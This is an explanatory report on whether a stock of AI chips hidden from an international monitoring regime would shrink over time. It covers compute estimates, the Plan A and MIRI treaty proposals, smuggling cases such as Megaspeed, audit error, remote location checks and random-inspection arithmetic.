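# Untracked AI chips: whether the stock outside a monitoring regime shrinks over time

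## AI chips outside a monitoring regime

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Nvidia's H100 and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) are well-known examples, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. The chips supply compute, the computing power available for AI work, and AI developers want as much of it as they can get. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure.

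Some researchers and policy groups want governments to regulate AI through the chips it runs on, largely because chips are easier to track than the other things that go into AI. Algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time. Few firms can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces the advanced silicon wafers and the advanced packaging for the leading ones, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases of AI hardware. Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide power draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Epoch AI estimates that one large site, the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI tracks sites like this using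 satellite images and permits, but these methods reveal much less about small installations.

A monitoring regime is a set of rules and inspections that lets governments know where AI chips are and check their use. Owners would first register the chips they already have. Inspectors would later audit the register against other records and the machines on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lays out a treaty of this general type, with an appendix on ways to locate existing chips. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a US-China agreement, would rely on auditing data centers and tracking 98.5% of chips, according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remainder would be untracked chips, which are working AI chips whose location or owner the inspectors do not know.

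No international monitoring regime exists as of December 2026. IFP, a US think tank, was still urging Washington in 2026 to use its AI talks with China to "prepare verification measures". The rules in force are national, chiefly US export controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the government had tightened these controls again by early December. They restrict who may buy certain chips but don't create a register of where all the chips are. Nobody has yet observed whether an untracked stock grows or shrinks under a monitoring regime, so the evidence has to come from related cases: smuggling under export controls, the lifespan of data-center hardware, and arms control.

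### The world's stock of AI chips

Some AI chips are many times more powerful than others, so quantities of them are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. A TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips and deliberately weakened ones count for less. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about 0.32 of an H100, and an H20, which Nvidia downgraded for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15.

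These are specifications on paper, and real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. For running agents, at least, the unit probably understates how much new chips outperform old ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the world total was 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. Growth has been very fast, though it seems to be slowing a little. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the average since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. On Epoch AI's figures, the stock tripled in 2025, and the most recent yearly figure is a 2.6-fold rise. If that pace has held since March, extrapolation puts the total now at close to 40 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch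 Brief* that the compute manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad.

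Figures by location differ somewhat. Epoch's customs-based estimates place 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on those estimates, adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The two Chinese shares differ because China relies more on weaker chips. Claims about hidden chips need to be read with this in mind, since measuring by chips rather than compute can change a figure by nearly a factor of two.

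Concentrated ownership makes a first count easier. The records of five companies would account for most of the world's compute, and all five are under one government's jurisdiction. Inspectors who knew who owned the chips would know which company to approach, but not necessarily who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

### Why a first count would miss some

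Epoch AI's attempts to count chips from public evidence give some idea of where the gaps would be. Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model, which works from revenue and prices, gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. The difference of 460,000 chips is for a single product line from the manufacturer with the best disclosures. The data are worse for Huawei, where Epoch relies on outside analysts' estimates and warns users not to take its ranges "too literally".

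Inspectors with legal powers would do better than this, because they could demand Nvidia's shipping records instead of inferring sales from revenue. But a seller's records may not trace chips past the first buyer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers and not the company that will run them. Installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch's ownership totals exclude unsold inventory, and they put a "significant minority" of compute in an "Other" category for customers who are not large cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese buyers. Looking for buildings does not account for all the chips either, since Epoch's dataset of the largest data centers covered only 26% of world compute in March 2026.

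Chips sold in 2023 or earlier are a related problem. Many are probably still in service, and the earlier a chip was sold, the more chances it has had to change hands. But these chips account for fairly little compute, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's stock even if no chip ever wore out.

Smuggled chips are harder to bring into a monitoring regime because the people who have them broke the law to get them, which gives them a reason to avoid registering. Nanos and colleagues report that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

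A state could also divert chips deliberately, signing an agreement and registering most of its chips but holding some back. This poses a different problem for inspectors, because the government that should be helping them count the chips would be hiding some of them. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, would also control some of the production records that inspectors would want to check the register against.

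Even a count that missed only 1% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would leave about 200,000 outside the monitoring regime. In February 2025, the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 1, was that size.

### Who would hold untracked chips

The holder of an untracked chip is the state, company or person that has it. The type of holder matters a lot, because each type would lose chips in different ways and probably at very different speeds.

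A state programme can pay for electricity, spare parts and guards without having to turn a profit, so broken hardware and lack of money pose little threat to it. It is more vulnerable to the people involved. Any of the engineers, managers and officials who have to know about a secret data center might talk, and a new leader may decide that the secret is no longer worth the risk.

Companies hold chips to earn money, which involves customers, accountants, lenders, and employees who leave for competitors, any of whom could expose undeclared chips. A company also has lawful business to lose, so if penalties are heavy and inspectors are competent, its managers may prefer to declare the chips themselves.

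Private owners and smugglers hold smaller lots, and few people need to know about each one, so leaks matter less. But they may struggle to get repairs, police may seize their chips, and many would sell to the highest bidder. A buy-back, which pays holders for chips they hand in and usually offers immunity from punishment, is most likely to work with these holders.

Chips can also move between these groups. If a smuggler sells a thousand chips to a secret state programme, the smuggler has fewer chips but the total untracked stock stays the same. If anything, the sale leaves the regime worse off, because the new holder can look after the chips.

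### How the untracked stock changes

Simple bookkeeping is enough to describe the total. Let S be the number of untracked chips at the start of a year. Then

S(next year) = S(1 − r) + N

where r is the loss rate, the fraction of the untracked stock that is found, surrendered or broken during the year, and N is the inflow, the number of chips that newly become untracked in the same year. The stock shrinks only if losses exceed inflow, that is, if rS is greater than N.

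Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first count misses 100,000 chips and the loss rate is 10% a year. With no inflow, 90,000 remain after one year and about 35,000 after ten. With an inflow of 5,000 a year, about 67,000 remain after ten years, and the stock never falls below 50,000, because at that level the 5,000 chips lost each year equal the 5,000 added. In general the stock settles at N/r, the yearly inflow divided by the loss rate. An inflow of 10,000 a year therefore keeps it at 100,000, and an inflow of 20,000 pushes it up towards 200,000, even if the regime finds hidden chips every year.

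The loss rate will probably fall over time, even if inspectors and holders don't change their behaviour. Suppose smugglers hold half of the 100,000 chips and lose 30% a year, while a state programme holds the other half and loses 5%. The overall loss rate starts at 17.5%. After five years with no inflow, the smugglers have about 8,400 chips left and the state has about 38,700, so the overall rate has dropped to around 9.5%. It drops because the smugglers' chips are lost faster and make up a shrinking share of the stock. Anyone who extrapolates from a regime's first few years will therefore tend to be too optimistic about later losses.

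Whether the untracked stock shrinks also depends on whether it is measured in chips or in compute. If 10,000 old A100s break and 5,000 chips as powerful as a TPUv7 replace them, the number of untracked chips falls by 5,000, but untracked compute rises by more than 8,000 H100-equivalents.

### Stock and share

The claim that untracked chips will matter less over time can mean either that the hidden stock will shrink or that it will stay the same size while the rest of the world's stock grows. In the second case, if ten of the world's 100 equally powerful chips were hidden and the total grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent pace, the hidden share would fall from 10% to 4% after one year.

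| | Tracked chips | Untracked chips | Untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first count | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| One year later | 240 | 10 | 4% |
| Two years later | 615 | 10 | 1.6% |

In two years the untracked share has fallen by more than four-fifths, even though inspectors have found none of the hidden chips. Even if the hidden stock grew by half each year, to 15 chips and then to 22 or 23, its share would still drop to about 6% and then 3.5% with the same tracked totals.

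If the concern is that a secret project will overtake the projects under inspection, the share of chips outside the regime is roughly the right measure to watch, because it compares the two sides. But a fall in that share is almost no reassurance if the concern is that a secret project will build a dangerous system at all. Ten hidden chips can do the same work whether the rest of the world has 90 or 615, and better algorithms would let them do more.

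The hidden chips' share falls by itself only while the tracked stock keeps growing, but a regime meant to slow AI down might well limit the production of new chips. If the tracked stock stays at 90, the ten hidden chips remain 10% of the total until somebody finds them, their holders hand them in, or they break.

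## Three views of what happens to untracked chips

Much of the argument over whether untracked chips would dwindle dates from the summer of 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A and readers criticized it in detail on the forum LessWrong. Some of them expect the hidden stock to shrink. Others think a determined government could maintain it for decades. A third group doubts that the number of chips will matter for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer. Nobody in that debate made a complete case for any of these views, so the versions below combine remarks from several people who don't agree on everything. The AI Futures Project doesn't fit neatly into any of the three camps.

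### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* lays out Plan A as a year-by-year scenario. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and the world puts off building it until 2040. The six authors call this "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do forecast what would happen if governments adopted it.

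Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would bring chips under control in three steps. First, they would take joint control of new chips by ordering the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers, and by placing auditors in the factories. Next, they would locate existing chips. Most of these are in data centers that are too big and use too much power to hide, and inspectors would find the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others. Finally, each country would move its chips into licensed data centers that the other could inspect.

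Alexander reports that the plan's authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips this way, leaving 1.5% hidden. According to one reader's notes on the plan, their 80% interval for the unmonitored share of the world's compute has an optimistic end of 0.1%. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2026, 1.5% would be about 300,000 and 0.1% about 20,000. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that owners could declare. That figure describes where the compute is before anyone has a treaty to evade, so it's weaker evidence about what inspectors would miss.

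One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project. In a reply on LessWrong, the AI Futures Project put this project at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, roughly half of which go to AI research and development. The project therefore has 0.25% of the world's compute, a sixth of the 1.5% figure. The two percentages would agree if the 1.5% were a share of China's chips and China had about a sixth of the world total. That reading is possible, since Alexander applies the percentage both to all existing chips and to each country's, but a sixth is well above what Chinese companies own today.

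Alexander ranks the hidden 1.5% as the second-biggest danger of going too slowly, after the collapse of the agreement itself. He assumes the worst case, in which the cheating government uses its hidden chips to train the most dangerous military AI it can. He reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that the government would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project attributes this to the difference in compute. Plan A would try to get most AI progress from adding chips, which a secret project can't match, and less from better algorithms, which a secret project could copy.

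Plan A can work even if the hidden stock never shrinks, as long as it stays small next to the tracked stock until about 2040. This depends on the agreement holding. Plan A places new data centers where the rival power could destroy them, to deter both sides from breaking the deal. If the deal collapsed and the two sides destroyed each other's new data centers, hidden chips would make up a much larger share of the remaining chips.

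The authors also expect to catch a covert project that size. By 2040 in the scenario, they are "very confident there's no covert project", because of new technology such as reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI use without exposing private data. They think detection is very likely even without these. Elsewhere in the LessWrong discussion, one author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds if AI stops at the level of top human experts, which is roughly where Plan A would pause it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, is more cautious about covert projects in general, saying that team members had different intuitions about them while writing and still have "substantial uncertainty".

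### The stock shrinks

The fullest argument that untracked chips will become fewer comes from a reader of Plan A. The AI Futures Project had also sketched an alternative, Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development for a long time. The reader objected that Plan S let chip factories expand and chip research continue, so the world would have far more compute when the shutdown ended, and AI would advance even faster. The reader thought it would be better to reduce the number of chips, and that hidden chips might then dwindle too, for several reasons.

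Attitudes could harden, as "culture change makes it more and more outrageous to hide chips". Each time someone involved is replaced, there is also another chance that someone closes a hidden site or reports it. The two effects would reinforce each other if new recruits grew up thinking of hidden chips the way most people now think of hidden chemical weapons.

The reader thinks holders will also be tempted to run their chips "in ways that would degrade them", or to sell them to a buy-back programme. Someone with a small stock wants as much work out of it as possible. The comment doesn't go into the engineering, but presumably this means running the chips hot and without breaks, and accepting more breakdowns later. A patient holder could avoid that by running them less, but would then get less computing done each year, so the regime gains something either way.

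Finally, the reader argues that intelligence agencies' progress accumulates. An agency that rules out one site this year can look elsewhere next year, and an old purchase record may make sense once an informant comes forward.

Even if each of these causes is weak, together they can shrink the stock substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing norms, staff turnover, wear, buy-backs and spying each independently remove 4% of the stock a year. Together they remove about 18% a year, leaving only 13% of the original stock after ten years if nothing replaces the losses. If one of the five has no effect, about 20% is left after ten years. So evidence against a single mechanism, such as evidence that insiders rarely talk, can't settle whether the stock shrinks. The decline would be much less smooth for one large state-run site, since a single informant could expose all its chips at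 once.

Other readers in the AI Futures Project discussion made similar points. One proposed shutting down the machines that print advanced chips, so that the existing stock would shrink through attrition. Governments could speed this up by buying chips to destroy them or use them for other work, such as scientific simulation. Another reader thought that GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes, "probably mostly break after about 5 years of use", and put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. This reader expected the US and China to bomb any covert project they found the other running, and argued that neither would start one because both would foresee this.

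The reader who listed the reasons for a decline wanted the world to be able to restart AI development years later "with much less compute", which would limit how fast AI could then advance. That requires the number of hidden chips to actually fall. If governments had destroyed most of the chips they knew about, anyone who had kept a few hundred thousand could own a large share of those left. This kind of shutdown might therefore fail because of a hidden stock that would be tolerable under Plan A.

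### The stock lasts or refills

The opposing case is mainly about governments, which can afford repairs and don't need the buy-back money. A government can also choose staff for their loyalty and keep the group small, so fewer new people learn the secret. If it is saving its chips for a crisis, it can run them gently. Several people in the LessWrong debate made parts of this argument, but nobody combined them.

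A reader on the AI Futures Project forum argued that fear of AI would not stop governments from cheating. In the reader's simple model of two countries, each can always gain power over the other by building a more powerful AI than would be best for both. If both come to fear AI more, they will agree on a stricter limit for its capabilities and then break that one too. Another participant answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The first reader agreed that this could matter, but said that compliance would then depend on honour and transparency rather than on fear of AI, which only determines how strict the rules are.

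This is a problem for the argument from changing norms. People who become more afraid of AI may demand tighter rules without becoming more willing to expose their own government's hidden chips. Officials could even justify the hidden stock to themselves as a precaution against the other side's cheating. Norms would shrink the stock only if people came to see hiding chips as wrong even when their own country does it.

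Another reader thought that Plan A prepares for the wrong kind of cheating. Threats of retaliation deter a government from leaving the treaty or building a secret data center, but this reader thought governments rarely make such open moves and are more likely to cheat steadily and deniably, at a level too low to provoke a response. That would mean a small inflow of untracked chips each year, so the stock would level off, as in the bookkeeping above, and never reach zero.

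Large numbers of chips have evaded government controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is more than the AI Futures Project assumes for its hypothetical covert project. But these chips moved under export controls far weaker than Plan A's rules, and a secret state programme couldn't simply collect them all.

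The AI Futures Project uses the idea of a lasting hidden stock of chips to defend Plan A against more drastic proposals. When a reader asked why governments shouldn't dismantle the chip industry altogether, one author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but described how it could go wrong. In that scenario, the economy has recovered by 2040 and talks on restarting AI are dragging on. Meanwhile, a covert project with 100,000 GPUs has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Under Plan A, the same 100,000 chips would give little advantage because the tracked projects would have far more.

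This would require the covert project to keep its chips working, or replace them, for ten years without anyone giving it away. The reader answered that chips breaking after about five years would "really hurt the covert project" if it couldn't find new ones, and doubted that anyone except the US or China could hide 100,000 GPUs. The author had already conceded that it wasn't obvious "either way how it would go". Oddly, the hidden stock looks most durable in the AI Futures Project's criticism of a rival plan, but the group can expect to detect most covert projects and still worry about the one it misses, without contradicting itself.

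### A small stock becomes enough

People who worry most about better algorithms can accept that hidden chips will become rarer. They are concerned about effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a holder loses half its chips while algorithms become four times as efficient, its effective compute doubles.

A LessWrong critic of the AI Futures Project thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that an AI could reach superhuman ability on fairly ordinary machines. The critic cites AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the right approach is known. A monitoring regime could then fail even if it found nearly every hidden chip, because the few it missed would be enough to train a superintelligence.

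In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supports Plan A but concedes much of this. He writes that an AI that takes a city-sized data center to train today may later need only a university's hardware, and that agreements between countries that don't trust each other will then become impossible, "because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers". He gives this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades. Another reader wanted Plan A to stop assuming that advanced AI still needs enormous compute, and to treat whether it does as the main warning sign.

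According to a further comment, hardware and software each tend to improve 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, so after a five-year pause an AI system that once cost $1 billion to train might cost roughly $1 million to $10 million. This overstates the effect for hidden chips, because half of the assumed improvement comes from newer hardware, which a holder stuck with old chips would not get.

The AI Futures Project accepts that ideas spread and would require companies to publish all their AI research. It expects this to slow the search for better algorithms, since companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries that rivals can use at once. Regulators would also steer companies towards making progress by adding chips. On a podcast, Romeo Dean, a co-author, accepted that publication could still motivate researchers, much as it does in universities. He agreed that the "load-bearing part"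 of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

One reader doubted that regulators could manage this and imagined how they might fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper on a training method that seems only to make its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but the responsible US agency has 200 staff and a long list of other complaints. By the time the agency makes progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. The reader guessed that rules like these could slow progress by at most a factor of two, and was more confident that governments could control chips and factories, because these are physical objects.

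In Plan A's favour, another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, and therefore doubted that a small laboratory would stumble on a method that needed very little. Plan A similarly distinguishes a better optimisation method, which spreads easily once published, from a huge library of training exercises or software built around particular chips, which do not. If most progress is of the kind that does not spread easily, a covert project would gain much less from reading other people's research than the overall rate of progress suggests. A rare breakthrough that did work on old chips would still worry everyone in the exchange, and Plan A acknowledges that such a discovery would go straight to any covert project.

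The critic who expects a breakthrough would restrict the spread of research, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for leaks. China and the United States would each place officials in the other's laboratories. One participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. The critic largely agreed, saying that the main benefit would be delay. The secrecy would keep dangerous methods away from smugglers and companies, but the two states best able to hide chips would still know those methods.

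The AI Futures Project objected instead that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. One author was open to going further if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, produced the 2025 draft treaty whose appendix deals with locating existing chips. Under that draft, a coalition led by the US and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how owners use them. The coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's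 safe AI applications, and the halt on further AI development would last until it could continue without catastrophic risk.

Under Plan A, a hidden project's competitors would have vastly more compute, but the project could read their research. Under MIRI's draft, its competitors would have stopped training more capable systems, so even slow progress might put it ahead, though it would have fewer published ideas to work with. A shrinking hidden stock would therefore help MIRI's plan more. If the stock doesn't shrink, the plan's limits on research would still help by keeping old chips from becoming much more useful. On this point MIRI is closer to the critics who worry about algorithms than to the AI Futures Project.

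### Where the views part

The first four disagreements in the table are about the number of hidden chips. The last is about whether that number matters.

| Point in dispute | Reason to expect the problem to shrink | Reason to expect it to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | New staff, new leaders and changing norms lead to leaks | A state can pick loyal people and tell few of them |
| Surrender | Buy-backs tempt holders to sell | A state doesn't need the money |
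| Wear | Holders run scarce chips hard and break them | Careful use and repairs keep them working |
| New chips | Auditors control what leaves the factories | Even a small yearly inflow keeps the stock alive |
| Algorithms | Most advances need more compute than a hidden project has | One efficient method could make a small stock enough |

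## Whether repeated audits find what the first count missed

The AI Futures Project expects a first count to miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. Inspectors would keep auditing for years and might find some of the missing chips. But an audit can show that chips are missing without showing where they are, and it shrinks the untracked stock only if inspectors find them.

### From the factory to the data center

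Inspectors could search for chips or for the buildings that house them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend focusing on the chips. Developers are getting better at training a single AI across several data centers, so an illegal project might not need one conspicuous building. It would still have to get its chips from a narrow supply chain.

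An audit would begin at the chip factories. Their records show how many silicon wafers they processed and how many working chips came out, which sets the maximum number of chips that can exist anywhere.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would then trace the chips through several years of sales and shipping records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. MIRI thinks even a secret government programme will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Tao Burga of IFP told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that US export officials have no reliable way to trace chips today.

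Owners would separately declare their chips. MIRI's draft would require this of anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart would also have them install security cameras to make sure no chips leave between visits.

Finally, the auditors would put the figures together:

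missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found

Scrapped chips are hard to audit because a company that reports throwing away 5,000 worn-out chips may have sold them instead. MIRI suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that officials can certify their destruction and nobody can repair them for use elsewhere.

Under MIRI's scheme, each country's own authorities would see the complete sales records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. This works for catching companies and smugglers. But if a government is hiding chips, the officials who see its country's full records work for that same government.

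### Why the gap is only an estimate

Every number in that subtraction has an error, and the errors can be as large as the result. In an invented example, factories made 20 million chips, give or take 100,000. Owners have scrapped 1 million, give or take 100,000, and inspectors have found 18.7 million, give or take 50,000. That leaves a gap of 300,000 chips. If the three errors are independent standard deviations, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 150,000. The 95% range is about two standard deviations either way, so it runs from zero to 600,000, and the auditors couldn't rule out that no chips were missing.

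Later audits could narrow this range. Suppose that after a few years, recyclers' receipts and repeat counts have cut the errors on scrapped and found chips to 20,000 each. The combined error falls only to about 104,000, because production is just as uncertain as before. If investigators then use the factories' old test records to cut the production error to 30,000, the combined error drops to about 41,000, and a gap of 300,000 would almost certainly be real. Investigators might instead find from those records that the factories made fewer chips than previously thought, which would lower the estimate of the untracked stock even if no missing chips had been found.

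Repeating the same audit averages out random counting errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how many chips failed testing at the factory. That mistake distorts every audit by the same amount until someone corrects it.

Trade statistics can show a large mismatch that doesn't measure the number of hidden chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues still think many of the machines contain AI chips, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average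 of $350,000 to $450,000.

Estimates based on detected smuggling have a different problem because they depend on how much smuggling goes undetected. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a 2026 report on tracking chips for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares smuggling to an iceberg in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). He says it matters a lot whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. If investigators have detected 100,000 chips, the total is 200,000 at 50% hidden and a million at 90%.

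Epoch AI tries to get around this by estimating the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legitimate sellers and once from evidence of resale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other. Auditors could make similar comparisons, for example between sales records and electricity use.

### The Megaspeed case

Investigators are now attempting this kind of reconciliation. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials noticed that its chip imports didn't match the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI summarises it, suggests that tens of thousands of chips were missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. *Verification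 methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that governments look for this sort of mismatch in customs data.

It has been much harder to establish how many chips went where. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that the number of chips diverted to China remained unknown even after Nvidia's chief executive testified in Congress in December 2026. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The reported value of those later imports was $787 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia's sales records therefore aren't enough, and McGuire thinks investigators also need to work with all of Nvidia's customers.

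Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A company-funded census is weaker than an independent audit, but it would give investigators a list to check against shipping records.

Investigators have found it easier to trace individual machines. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* that Bloomberg traced one server rack at a Chinese data center to the manufacturer Gigabyte. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026), Gigabyte has said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia. Investigators can use a match like this to identify which shipping record to distrust, then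 check the other machines in the same shipment. Each discovery can therefore lead to others, which is probably the best reason to expect later audits to find chips that the first count missed.

Investigators should work faster under a treaty than they have in the Megaspeed case, because they would have more power to demand records across borders. But Megaspeed should be relatively easy to audit, since it has known premises and lawful business to protect, and nobody has published a full count a year after the mismatch became public.

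### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can't visit every chip every week, so several groups have proposed checking locations remotely. In the most popular scheme, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

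Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply t milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 150t kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. Using several servers narrows the area, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles, which is nearly always enough to identify the country.

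The CSET researchers compared five ways of locating chips: inspectors' visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic methods such as GPS or timed replies. They judged only inspectors' visits and timed replies to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspectors' visits never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies, Feldgoise told Tavenner. But he said that timed replies have "serious limitations" and recommended visits as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. He also thought it impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

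CSET was studying export controls, where a government can set conditions before a chip leaves the country. A monitoring regime would also have to deal with millions of chips already sold. The Foundation for American Innovation is optimistic about these. Nvidia has acknowledged that its chips can already collect the necessary data, so a software update might be enough, and a small team has demonstrated the technique on an H100.

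In its draft, MIRI is more doubtful, because owners could decline the update. MIRI suggests bundling it with security patches that owners want, but expects this to work mainly on private holders. It also thinks current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. They suggest that a second processor alongside an existing chip could do the reporting instead, although it too would need protection against tampering.

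Another idea is to identify chips without the key, using characteristics of the hardware itself, as Tee and Happel do in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly in small tests. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method would work on millions of chips whose holders may be trying to defeat it.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is meaningless without context. A chip in Singapore could serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This ambiguity is a serious problem for export controls, which depend on who uses a chip. It matters less under a monitoring regime, because inspectors who know where a chip is can go there and find out who is using it.

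The bigger limitation for finding untracked chips is that inspectors cannot time a reply from a chip whose holder never connects it to the network. Remote checks would therefore be most useful for keeping track of registered chips, since inspectors could investigate any that stopped responding. They would help find chips that are already missing mainly by elimination. If 99% of registered chips respond, inspectors have more time to look for the rest.

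### What random inspections can find

Inspectors can also save time by visiting a random sample of the sites on the register. Let p be the fraction of listed sites that break the rules and n the number of sites inspectors visit. Each randomly chosen site is honest with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are honest is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

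If 1% of sites break the rules, 300 inspections find at least one of them with about 95% probability, because the chance that all 300 inspected sites comply is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This probability is almost the same whether the list contains 10,000 sites or 100,000. It assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation. If they recognise only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the probability falls to about 78%.

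Repeated audits help a lot when violations are rare. If only one site in a thousand breaks the rules, 300 inspections have a 26% chance of finding one. With a new random sample of 300 every year, the chance of finding at least one within ten years is about 95%, provided the offenders stay on the list and keep breaking the rules.

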